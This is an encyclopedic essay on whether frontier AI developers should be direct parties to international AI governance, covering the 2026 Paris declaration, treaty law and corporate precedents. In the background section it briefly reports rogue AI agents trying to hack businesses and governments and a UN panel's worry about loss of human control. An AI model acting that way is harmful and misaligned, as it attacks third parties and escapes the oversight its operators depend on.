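# Frontier AI companies as direct parties to international AI governance arrangements

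## Background: developers, treaties and the AI summits

International AI governance consists of the agreements, standards and institutions through which countries try to manage the effects of artificial intelligence beyond their own borders. Until 2023, most people who proposed international controls on the most advanced AI assumed that governments would make the agreements and then regulate companies at home. Since November 2023, companies have also taken part by putting their names to statements and commitments and agreeing to let government bodies test their models. On 9 November 2026, ten of them signed a declaration in Paris together with six governments. Such a company is a party to the arrangement in a loose, non-legal sense, because it has agreed to it in its own name and has obligations under it.

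### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any model of its time can do. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, whereas older AI systems did a single job, such as recognising faces. A frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier today. To build a frontier model, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the data well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The result is a file of weights, which the developer can keep on its own servers while selling access over the internet. If the developer instead publishes the file, anyone with enough computing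 power can run the model, and nobody can recall it.

Few companies can afford this. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026), a report on the June 2026 summit of the G7 (the Group of Seven large industrial democracies), ranked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the most powerful AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and DeepMind is based in London but owned by Google. All three were represented at a lunch at the summit, as was Meta, also American, which sent its chief AI officer. The heads of some smaller firms came too: Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan, Synthesia from Britain and Cohere from Canada. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the gathering that the democracies should aim to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. He was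 alluding to China, the only other major AI power, whose developers include DeepSeek.

The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a handful of private firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. These firms also have much of the expertise. States still control markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, and they can give orders to the firms, but Chesterman sees little reason to expect states and firms to use their power towards the same end.

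Frontier models can create risks outside the country where they were developed. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories declared that these models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". A company in California can sell access to a user in Lagos or Oslo on the day of release, and that user can use the model to attack a hospital's software in a third country. Anthropic developed Mythos to find flaws in computer code so that defenders could repair them, but cybersecurity experts fear it could equally speed up attacks on the same systems, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

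Some of the harm can occur without a malicious user. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that rogue agents have tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI examined one incident involving agents and, according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion*, described the possible loss of human control as a concern for collective security. The problem is also economic, since a company may respond to tighter rules in one country by moving work to a more permissive one. Chesterman uses the legal term "regulatory arbitrage" for this.

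In June 2026, days before the G7 summit, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. KSAT reported that Anthropic disputed the need for the order but complied by taking the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The American government could do this without a treaty because the company was under its jurisdiction. The other G7 governments had no comparable power over Anthropic. President Emmanuel Macron of France could only plead with Washington for access, and the leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners" abroad might get it.

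### How a treaty is made, and what soft law is

A treaty is a written agreement, usually between states, that binds them under international law. Government negotiators settle the text, and representatives of each state then sign it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to carry the treaty out, but it does oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents to be bound, and national constitutions usually give the legislature a say in it. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. In Britain, the government must lay the treaty before Parliament, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications.

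Treaty obligations reach companies through domestic law, which is the last step. A British court will not apply a treaty until Parliament has passed an Act to give it effect, while in France a ratified and published treaty ranks above ordinary statutes. In both cases, the company answers to its national authorities. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, states agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the American government then imposed limits on DuPont and other American producers through its own environmental regulations. DuPont did not sign the protocol and could not have done so, since companies generally lack the legal capacity to make treaties.

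The Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989, some sixteen months after its adoption. Chesterman cites it as evidence that swift action is sometimes possible, but he thinks it unusual. He argues that major changes in international institutions have mostly followed a catastrophe, and he finds neither a scientific consensus on AI nor much willingness to coordinate. Still, states have begun to negotiate. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the British hosts and other countries welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on a first intergovernmental AI treaty. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the treaty as concerned with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024.

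Most of what governments have agreed about AI is soft law, meaning written undertakings or standards that guide conduct without being legally binding. Summit communiqués and voluntary codes for companies are both examples. Soft law is quick to adopt because no legislature has to approve it, and companies can sign it alongside governments because making a promise doesn't require the capacity to make treaties. But a signatory can drop the promise without breaking the law, unless some other rule covers the same conduct. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made this complaint about the November declaration. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, he said he had nothing against its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

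His objection is serious, though soft law can lead to binding law. Several participants at Bletchley Park suggested that the existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. A soft-law text may also leave out most of the world, even if it is easy to sign. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none.

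### AI safety institutes and safety frameworks

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced models. Britain launched the first one at the Bletchley Park summit so the government could do its own testing and research on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Without such a body, ministers depend on what the developer chooses to tell them. The institute's staff give a model difficult tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer network, and record how far it gets. They also try to bypass its safeguards with prompts. The British institute is not a regulator and has no general legal power to demand a model before release, so its early access depends on developers agreeing to it.

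The United States and Canada followed with institutes of their own. ISED Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes cooperation between the Canadian and British institutes as part of a "growing network" of such bodies. The British and American institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. They are now the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chesterman reads the British and American changes as part of a wider retreat from the concerns of 2023, though a new name does not necessarily mean that an institute's work has changed.

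A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it measures severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and decides what test result would count as reaching the threshold. It then tests new models as they are built. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework prescribes a response, such as tighter security around the weights, limits on who can use the model, or a delay to its release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published safety policies on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, and the summit's participants pressed every frontier developer to take such policies further.

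The weakness of a safety framework is that the company writes it, usually runs most of the tests, judges the results and can amend the policy when it likes. Some participants at Bletchley Park had in mind a stricter arrangement, in which governments would set "gates" and a model would have to be proven safe before it could pass through them. A safety framework also has gates, but the developer sets them and decides whether a model passes.

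### The summits

Governments and developers have met in a series of summits that began in Britain. The Paris meeting of November 2026 stands outside that series.

- **Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023.** Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit, with about 150 representatives of governments, industry, universities and civil society.
- **Seoul, 21–22 May 2024.** South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together, with some leaders attending by video.
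- **Paris, 10–11 February 2025.** France held the third, with India as co-chair, under the name AI Action Summit.
- **New Delhi, February 2026.** India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit.
- **Paris, 9 November 2026.** Macron gathered about fifty political leaders, company heads, researchers and others, in the room and by video, for a meeting that ended with a joint declaration.

The summit's mood changed along with its title in 2025. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and neither the US nor the UK signed the closing declaration. Sixty-one countries, including China, signed it, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Chesterman writes that many attendees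 found the event closer to a trade show for AI than a forum on managing it.

By autumn 2026 safety was back on the agenda of heads of government. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders behind it. They addressed their first demand to AI companies, but the companies were not signatories. Seven weeks later, companies and governments signed a joint declaration in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations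 also signed. Not all ten companies are frontier developers in the strict sense. Hugging Face is best known for hosting other people's models, and Synthesia for making videos with artificial presenters.

Some governments took part without signing the declaration. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did the American treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of the four countries is on the Canadian list. Global News did count Japan among the first endorsers, and the declaration remains open to new ones. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments had not signed, nor had Google or Meta.

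Of the ten companies on that list, only Cohere and Mistral AI signed alongside their home governments, so four of the six governments had no company from their own country among the signatories. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a text that their own governments had not signed. This could hardly happen under a treaty, because a developer would take on duties only after its state had done so. A joint declaration lets a foreign government obtain a promise from an American developer without waiting for the US government, but gives it no means of enforcing that promise.

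The developers have not argued that they should replace governments. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the G7 leaders in June, according to Japan Today, and he added that citizens should make the rules. OpenAI signed in Paris five months later. His statement and the signature are compatible if signing is only a promise to behave well. They are harder to reconcile if signing also gives a company a role in writing the rules, which raises the concern of regulatory capture, the bending of public rules towards the industry's interests. The open question is whether a company that builds the technology should sign the international arrangement itself or whether only its government should.

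## What it means for a company to be a party

A head of government and a chief executive who sign the same document do not necessarily take on the same obligations. A company can have several kinds of relationship to an international arrangement, and news reports that it has "joined" or "signed up" rarely make clear which.

A treaty party has duties under a treaty in international law. A contract party has made a legally enforceable agreement with a government, an international organisation or another private body. A signatory has signed a text, which may or may not be legally binding. A participant has a seat or a vote in the body that makes or supervises the rules, and may not have signed anything. An addressee has agreed to nothing, but is told or asked to behave in a certain way in a text written by others. A company can hold more than one of these positions at once.

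Until recently, technology companies appeared in United Nations texts mostly as addressees. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI, which is non-binding and "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws". This adds very little, since companies must already comply with the laws that apply to them. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) cites the resolution as an example of a structural problem: organisations like the UN are often badly suited, and often strongly opposed, to the direct participation of private companies.

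### Treaties and contracts

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules on treaties. Article 2 limits treaties to written agreements between states, and defines a party as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which it is in force. A company therefore cannot be a party to a treaty, even if it signs one. A document's title does not affect whether it is a treaty. States can call a binding treaty a declaration, and an agreement between a state and a company would fall outside the Convention even if it were titled "treaty".

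Article 3 preserves any legal force that an agreement between a state and "other subjects of international law" already has. These subjects are bodies other than states that hold rights or duties directly under international law. The Convention doesn't list them, but its drafters had mainly international organisations in mind. A second Vienna convention, the *VCLTIO* (1986), extended the definition of a treaty to written agreements between states and international organisations, or between such organisations. Only intergovernmental bodies count as international organisations, so the International Atomic Energy Agency can make a treaty but Microsoft cannot. Neither convention prevents a government from making a binding agreement with a company, but such an agreement depends on some other body of law, usually the contract law of a particular country.

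DuPont's duty to cut production under the Montreal Protocol was a derived obligation, because it came through American law. An obligation is direct when the company accepts it itself. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have an international duty to regulate AI because it might threaten human survival. If they are right, states would have to place derived obligations on AI developers too.

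An oil dispute between Britain and Iran tested whether a company's contract could also count as a treaty. In 1933 Iran, then called Persia, granted a concession to the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British firm in which the British government held a controlling stake. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, and the judges read this to mean treaties that Iran had accepted after September 1932. To bring the case within that jurisdiction, Britain argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain.

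In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952), the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that an oil company's concession from Iran was also a treaty between Iran and Britain, and found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. It called the concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation", which gave the two governments no rights or obligations toward each other. The League of Nations had helped to bring about the concession and placed it in its records, but the Court held that this did not make it a treaty. On the same reasoning, a contract between the French government and an American AI developer would create no duties for the United States. The Court did not decide whether the nationalisation was lawful or whether the company could have brought its own claim elsewhere.

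Two American oil companies brought such a claim against Libya in the 1970s. Texaco and California Asiatic held fourteen concessions there, granted between 1955 and 1968. Each contained an arbitration clause and a stabilisation clause, which protected the company's contractual rights from later changes to the petroleum regulations unless it consented. Libya nationalised 51% of the companies' interests in 1973 and the rest in 1974. The companies began arbitration, but Libya refused to name an arbitrator, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a French law professor, René-Jean Dupuy, to decide the case alone.

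Dupuy applied international law to the contracts, together with principles of Libyan law. According to the summary in TransLex's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), he held that this gave the company "specific international capacities" for interpreting and performing the contract, but did not make the company a state or the contract a treaty. He also rejected the defence that a sovereign state is free to go back on its commitments. Libya had exercised its sovereignty in making the promise, he reasoned, so it could not invoke that sovereignty to ignore it.

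The Texaco award is a fairly narrow precedent, though it is often cited as proof that a company can have a place in international law. Dupuy, the sole arbitrator, wrote it in a case in which Libya took no part, and awards of this kind do not bind later tribunals. Arbitrators in two similar cases, brought by BP and the American company Liamco, also found against Libya but, unlike Dupuy, refused to order it to restore the concessions. Texaco and its partner settled in 1977 for $152 million worth of Libyan crude oil. The award also protected companies from a government. A government that makes a binding contract with an AI developer could likewise limit its own freedom to tighten the rules later.

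### Five tests

The legal category alone tells a reader rather little. A contract may require almost nothing of a company, while a non-binding text may contain a promise so precise that anyone can see when the company has broken it. Five questions give a better idea of how far a company is really a party to an arrangement:

1. Did the company agree in its own name?
2. Does it owe specific duties?
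3. Does anyone owe it anything in return?
4. Does it have a say when the arrangement changes?
5. Can anyone hold it to account?

For the first question, a trade association's signature counts only if the association has authority to commit its members. A duty is specific if an outsider could check whether the company has performed it, as with "publish a report by March" but not "promote responsible innovation". In return, the company might receive a licence, a vote, a payment or a reciprocal promise. Its say in changes can range from a right to comment to a veto. Holding a company to account means being able to impose a consequence on it, for instance by winning damages, ending its contract or expelling it from a scheme. Bad publicity can also hurt a company, but it can do so even if the company has signed nothing.

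### Precedents with binding duties

Companies that explore the deep seabed for minerals owe duties directly to an international organisation. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals beneath the seabed beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, manages access to them. A private company must first find a state that belongs to the convention and will sponsor it. The company then signs a contract with the Authority, normally for fifteen years, that gives it the exclusive right to explore a defined area for a particular kind of mineral. In exchange, it carries out an agreed programme of work, collects environmental data, reports every year and pays fees.

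Sponsorship adds a derived obligation to the direct one, because the sponsoring state must use its own law to make the contractor comply. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained that this is a duty of due diligence. The state must pass suitable laws and supervise the company seriously, but it does not guarantee the result. If the state has met this duty and the contractor causes damage it cannot fully pay for, the state does not have to pay the rest. The judges acknowledged this gap and suggested that a trust fund might cover the shortfall.

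The Authority can fine a contractor, and for serious and persistent breaches it can suspend or end the contract. Either side can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber or, on some contractual questions, to commercial arbitration. A private company can therefore appear before an international tribunal in its own name, which is very unusual. The contractor must also agree to any revision of its contract, although only states vote on the Authority's general regulations.

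The seabed mining system works as long as a company needs permission from the International Seabed Authority. In 2011 Nauru Ocean Resources signed an exploration contract with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru, a Pacific island state of roughly 12,000 people. In April 2025 the company's Canadian parent, The Metals Company, applied through an American subsidiary for a permit to mine the Pacific seabed under American law. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which established the Authority. So even when a contractor is subject to a contract, a sponsoring state and a tribunal, its parent can still seek a permit from a government outside the system.

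The satellite organisation Intelsat was founded on two agreements, which allowed a private company to take part. Governments signed an intergovernmental agreement in 1971 as "Parties". Each government then either signed a separate Operating Agreement itself or chose a public or private telecommunications body to sign it as a "Signatory". The United States chose Comsat, a company with private shareholders, which Congress had authorised in a 1962 statute. Many other countries chose their state telephone authority.

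Comsat passed all five tests. It signed the Operating Agreement in its own name and had to contribute capital in proportion to its use of the satellites. It earned a return on that capital and could use the system. Votes on the board depended on investment, which gave Comsat a great deal of influence. The Signatories also voted on amendments to the Operating Agreement. Arbitrators could hear legal disputes, and a Signatory that failed to meet its obligations could lose its place. This is probably the nearest any private company has come to signing a treaty. But Comsat held its position only because the American government had chosen it, and the government gave it instructions on matters involving foreign policy. The arrangement lasted until 2001, when the members moved the satellite business into an ordinary private company.

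The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh bound companies without any government's signature. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing a five-year agreement with two global trade union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined. They promised to disclose which factories they used, pay for independent inspections, help make repairs affordable, and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, provided a neutral chair.

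If the committee could not settle a complaint, either side could take it to binding arbitration. The global unions brought two cases against brands in 2016, before a tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, and both ended in settlements. In the second, the company agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair factories. Walmart and Gap objected to the legal liability and set up a separate scheme with other North American retailers. States had an indirect role here too, because the New York Convention of 1958 requires national courts in its member countries to enforce most foreign arbitration awards.

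### Votes, codes and calls

At the International Labour Organization, employers have voted on international rules since 1919 without taking on obligations under them. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference. Delegates vote individually, and a new labour convention needs a two-thirds majority. Its obligations fall on the states that ratify it. The employers' delegates usually come from national federations, so an individual company participates at most indirectly and has not agreed to anything in its own name.

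These votes give employers considerable power. In 2012 the employers' group objected to how the organisation's experts had derived a right to strike from its convention on freedom of association. The dispute deadlocked the conference committee that reviews how countries apply the conventions, and for the first time the committee failed to agree on which cases to examine. The organisation guards against domination by business by giving workers as many votes as employers, and governments as many as the two groups together. A body that gave seats to companies alone would lack this balance.

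Private security firms made commitments before there was a body to monitor compliance. After several scandals involving armed contractors in Iraq, the Swiss government helped organise an International Code of Conduct, which 58 firms signed in Geneva in November 2010. They promised to limit their use of force, vet and train their staff, and report serious incidents. The promises are specific, but under the code's own terms they create no new legal obligations. In 2013, firms, governments and civil-society groups set up an association to certify and monitor companies and receive complaints. Each group holds a third of the board seats, and the association can suspend or expel a firm.

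By then more than 700 firms had signed the code, but only about 135 became founding members of the association. The difference suggests that many firms were more willing to sign a promise than to pay for someone to check it, though it does not measure bad faith, since some of the others may have closed, changed business or joined later. Expulsion matters most where clients insist on membership. Some governments have made membership a condition of their security contracts, and Swiss law requires certain firms to join, which gives the voluntary code more force than its text alone.

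President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. Microsoft, Google and Facebook supported it from the start, and hundreds of other companies and about 80 states eventually joined them. Supporters endorsed nine principles, including making digital products more secure throughout their life and discouraging private companies from "hacking back" at attackers. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken the first of these, and nobody was responsible for checking. Supporters did not have to report regularly and faced no penalty. The American government did not endorse the text until November 2021, three years after some of the country's largest technology companies did.

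The Christchurch Call of May 2019 had a narrower purpose. In March a gunman had killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, brought governments and companies together in Paris to adopt voluntary commitments on terrorist and violent extremist content. The text lists separate commitments for governments, for online service providers, and for both together. The companies agreed to take measures against uploads of such content, reduce the risks of livestreaming, examine how their algorithms might lead users to it, and report publicly on their work.

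The Call was more than a statement of values, since outsiders could at least see whether a company published a report. But each company decided for itself what counted as an effective measure, and no court or arbitrator could review its decision. Just before the summit, Facebook announced a tougher livestreaming policy, under which some users who broke its rules would immediately lose access to the feature for a time. The approaching summit may have hastened the change, but Facebook was also under heavy public pressure after the attack, so the change can't be credited to the Call alone. The supporters continued to meet and answered to a network of civil-society advisers, which had no power to punish them.

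### Where enforceable duties came from

| Arrangement | Own assent | Specific duties | Owed to the company | Say in changes | Means of holding it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed exploration contract | Yes | Yes | Exclusive right to explore | Over its contract, not the general rules | Fines, termination, tribunal, sponsoring state |
| Intelsat Operating Agreement | Yes | Yes | Return on capital, use of satellites | Weighted vote | Arbitration, loss of place |
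| International Labour Organization | No | No | Votes for employers as a group | Yes, through delegates | None under the conventions |
| Private security code and association | Yes | Yes | Certification for eligible members | Vote as one of three groups | Suspension or expulsion |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Little beyond shared control | Half the steering committee's company and union seats | Binding arbitration |
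| Paris Call, 2018 | Yes | Hardly any | Nothing enforceable | No formal vote | None |
| Christchurch Call, 2019 | Yes | Some | Governments' voluntary promises | Through discussion | None beyond publicity |

Companies were signing international texts alongside governments long before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but they seldom accepted duties that anyone could enforce. In the three clearest exceptions, a state or an arbitrator could hold the company to its promise, and for seabed contractors and Comsat, both could.

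Companies also had reasons to accept these duties. A mining firm wanted an exclusive claim that other members of the system would respect, and Comsat wanted a share in a worldwide satellite network. The clothing brands faced public anger over a disaster in their supply chain, and unions had a draft agreement ready. A frontier AI developer does not need a licence from any international body to train or sell a model, so governments that want a binding promise from it would have to offer something of value or apply pressure in some other way. Seven hand-picked cases cannot prove a general rule, but in both the security industry and Bangladesh, some companies stayed away when others accepted closer supervision or legal liability.

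A company's influence over an arrangement also has little to do with the duties it owes. Employers at the International Labour Organization can vote on conventions that place no direct duties on them, while seabed contractors owe detailed duties under regulations on which they have no vote. Regulatory capture is most likely when companies have influence without duties. Giving companies duties but no vote avoids that problem but gives them more reason to look for a way around the arrangement, as The Metals Company did in Washington.

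## Treaty proposals before 2023 and the assumption that only states sign

Seabed miners and clothing brands had already accepted international duties in their own name, but the scholars who first designed international rules for advanced AI wrote mainly for governments. Most wanted a treaty or an intergovernmental organisation with states as members, and expected each state to deal with the laboratories and companies on its territory. This assumption lasted about a decade, although several authors who relied on it also doubted parts of it.

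### Borrowing from weapons and dangerous science

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies*, Wilson (2013) proposed a single treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He thought only bioengineering was an immediate danger, because scientists had already made a bird flu virus that spread easily among ferrets, and anyone could order custom DNA online for a few thousand dollars. He expected AI to become dangerous later, and he wanted a treaty flexible enough to cover technologies that nobody yet worried about.

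Under Wilson's proposal, every state would have to join, so that private individuals could not avoid a ban by moving abroad. One such individual, the American physicist Richard Seed, hoped to be the first person to clone a human being and had threatened to do the work in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. States would also hesitate to restrain their own industries while foreign competitors stayed free.

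The treaty would rest on the precautionary principle, under which governments may or must act against a serious hazard before scientists have established how likely it is. Many treaties contain a weak version. Under the UN climate convention, for instance, states are only told not to use uncertainty as a reason for delay. Wilson wanted a version that compels action. An expert body would examine a technology and decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern". If there were, every state might have to restrict the technology, or ban it until researchers knew more, and its proponents could proceed only by rebutting the concern. His example was a swarm of tiny robots built to search for oil. If scientists could not estimate a risk at all, the experts could prescribe cheap precautions against the worst case, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons.

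A company developing the oil-hunting robots would carry the burden of proof under this scheme, but it would not be a party to the treaty. States would take on the treaty's duties and write them into domestic law, which would then bind the company. Wilson also gave a reason for not letting developers judge themselves. He reviewed the lawsuits that tried to stop CERN, the European physics laboratory, from operating its Large Hadron Collider, and concluded that scientists may have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own work. The conflict is larger for a company because it has a product to sell.

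In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, the Canadian lawyers Castel and Castel (2016) described machines that might rewrite their own software until they surpassed humans in virtually every domain, and asked what part international law could play in controlling them. They approached the question through autonomous weapons and looked first to the law of armed conflict. Members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, had begun expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. Treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear arms offered further precedents for a ban or restriction.

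Castel and Castel were not confident that a ban would hold. They warned that practically any engineer with a personal computer could develop the technology for a government, even one that had signed the treaty, without inspectors ever seeing the work. They also doubted that all states would agree to a ban, or that nuclear-style verification would stop cheats from gaining a strategic advantage. A company that builds powerful AI for its own customers poses a different problem from an engineer secretly helping a government, because the company works fairly openly and may be ahead of any government laboratory.

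Some writers on AI governance looked to nuclear control as a model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors can enter a privately run reactor because the state has agreed to let them in. In 2021, Chesterman proposed a similar agency for AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe examined the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946. Under that plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and licensed the rest. Private companies could have taken part in the dangerous activities only on the authority's terms. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and the authority was never created.

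*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records that scholars also borrowed from civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, health partnerships and financial standard-setting. Most of the organisations they drew on have governments or their agencies as members.

### An intergovernmental body with companies in the room

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith revised their 2018 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. It would bring together governments, companies and universities, whose combined knowledge would help policymakers regulate a field that few of them understood. The organisation would still be intergovernmental, which they defined as having a founding agreement under international law, members that are typically states, and at least one autonomous organ. Companies would take part in the discussions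 but would not join as states do.

One reason to invite AI developers to treaty talks was their expertise, since governments rarely have the knowledge or money to regulate a complex industry alone. Another was that rules agreed abroad often fail at home when a group with domestic influence was left out of the negotiations, or lost the argument there, and refuses to accept the result as legitimate. Erdélyi and Goldsmith took this point from the legal scholars Halliday and Shaffer, who call the problem "actor mismatch". An AI developer excluded from the talks could, for instance, lobby its own legislature to reject or weaken the treaty.

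Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed that the organisation begin with soft law. They counted a rule as soft if it was weak in precision, in binding force, or in the authority it gave a third party to interpret and enforce it. They thought soft law suited the early stage because states knew too little to agree on binding rules and would not readily share information about a technology with military uses. They also wrote that soft law was the only instrument directly open to non-state actors. That goes a little too far, since companies can make binding contracts with one another and with governments, but it helps explain why companies seeking a place in international AI governance have usually found one in non-binding texts.

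They thought stronger oversight and enforcement would probably become essential in the long run. A loose arrangement could become stricter, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did when it grew into the World Trade Organization. While the arrangement was voluntary, companies and governments could help write the same guidelines on fairly similar terms. A later treaty would bind only the states, and companies would go back to taking instructions from their national regulators.

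One existing body was already led by the private sector. In 2017, the World Economic Forum had opened a centre that designed and tested technology policies with selected governments. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought the centre had real influence, but ruled it out as the global regulator because it was not intergovernmental. They preferred to build on the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), UNESCO, or one of two newer forums. They thought an intergovernmental organisation had to lead in order to get governments involved and keep formal rules possible. They chose a state-led body deliberately, having considered and rejected one led by companies.

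They showed little concern about how companies might use their access. They suggested that it was in the interest of companies and other participants to work with governments and "implant their preferences into policy initiatives". They meant this as encouragement, but a critic of industry influence could cite it as a warning.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether the world needed one central AI organisation or could manage with many overlapping ones. Much of their evidence came from bargaining among states. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected a central AI body to face long negotiations too, partly because private industry knew so much more about the technology than governments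 did.

Their account of the 2015 Paris climate agreement concerns states, but it also bears on companies. Negotiators limited the agreement's legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval. This brought the United States in for a time but weakened the text. A declaration that companies sign in their own name avoids the Senate altogether, but its text may also be weaker as a result.

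Cihon and colleagues noticed that companies choose which forums to take part in. Representatives of leading firms joined the OECD's expert group on AI, but firms did not seem to give the same priority to UN efforts such as the Internet Governance Forum. A company can therefore strengthen one forum and deprive another of expertise without signing anything. Cihon and colleagues warned that a central organisation would offer lobbyists a single target, while in a scattered system powerful actors would have the resources to send people to every meeting. Even so, they gave firms only modest advice, which was to share technical knowledge and help forecast new policy problems. That would give companies some influence over the rules but no duties under them, much as employers have at the International Labour Organization.

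### The argument behind the proposals

These authors did not set out the case for leaving companies off the signature page as a formal argument. Its main steps are easy enough to reconstruct:

1. States will build the AI systems that matter most, or will control whoever does.
2. International law binds states, and states bind companies through domestic law.
3. States, or an international body acting for them, can inspect the work.
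4. Only states can force anyone to comply.

If all this is true, states should make the agreement and companies have no need to sign it.

People who started from weapons naturally believed that states would build the most important systems, since governments had commissioned the atomic bomb and still buy military drones. That belief was already doubtful in March 2016, when a program from DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Companies have since built almost all frontier models. The claim about state control has proved more accurate, at least for governments with a frontier developer on their own territory, as Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. A treaty would give other governments such control only indirectly, and only if the American government joined.

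International law reaches companies mostly through states, with seabed contractors a rare exception. A treaty without the United States would therefore not bind OpenAI or Anthropic at home, though its members could still set conditions for selling models in their own markets. Wilson recognized this problem and called for every state to join. Few treaties achieve that, and a strict one is even less likely to because, as Cihon and colleagues explain, the more an agreement demands, the fewer states will accept it.

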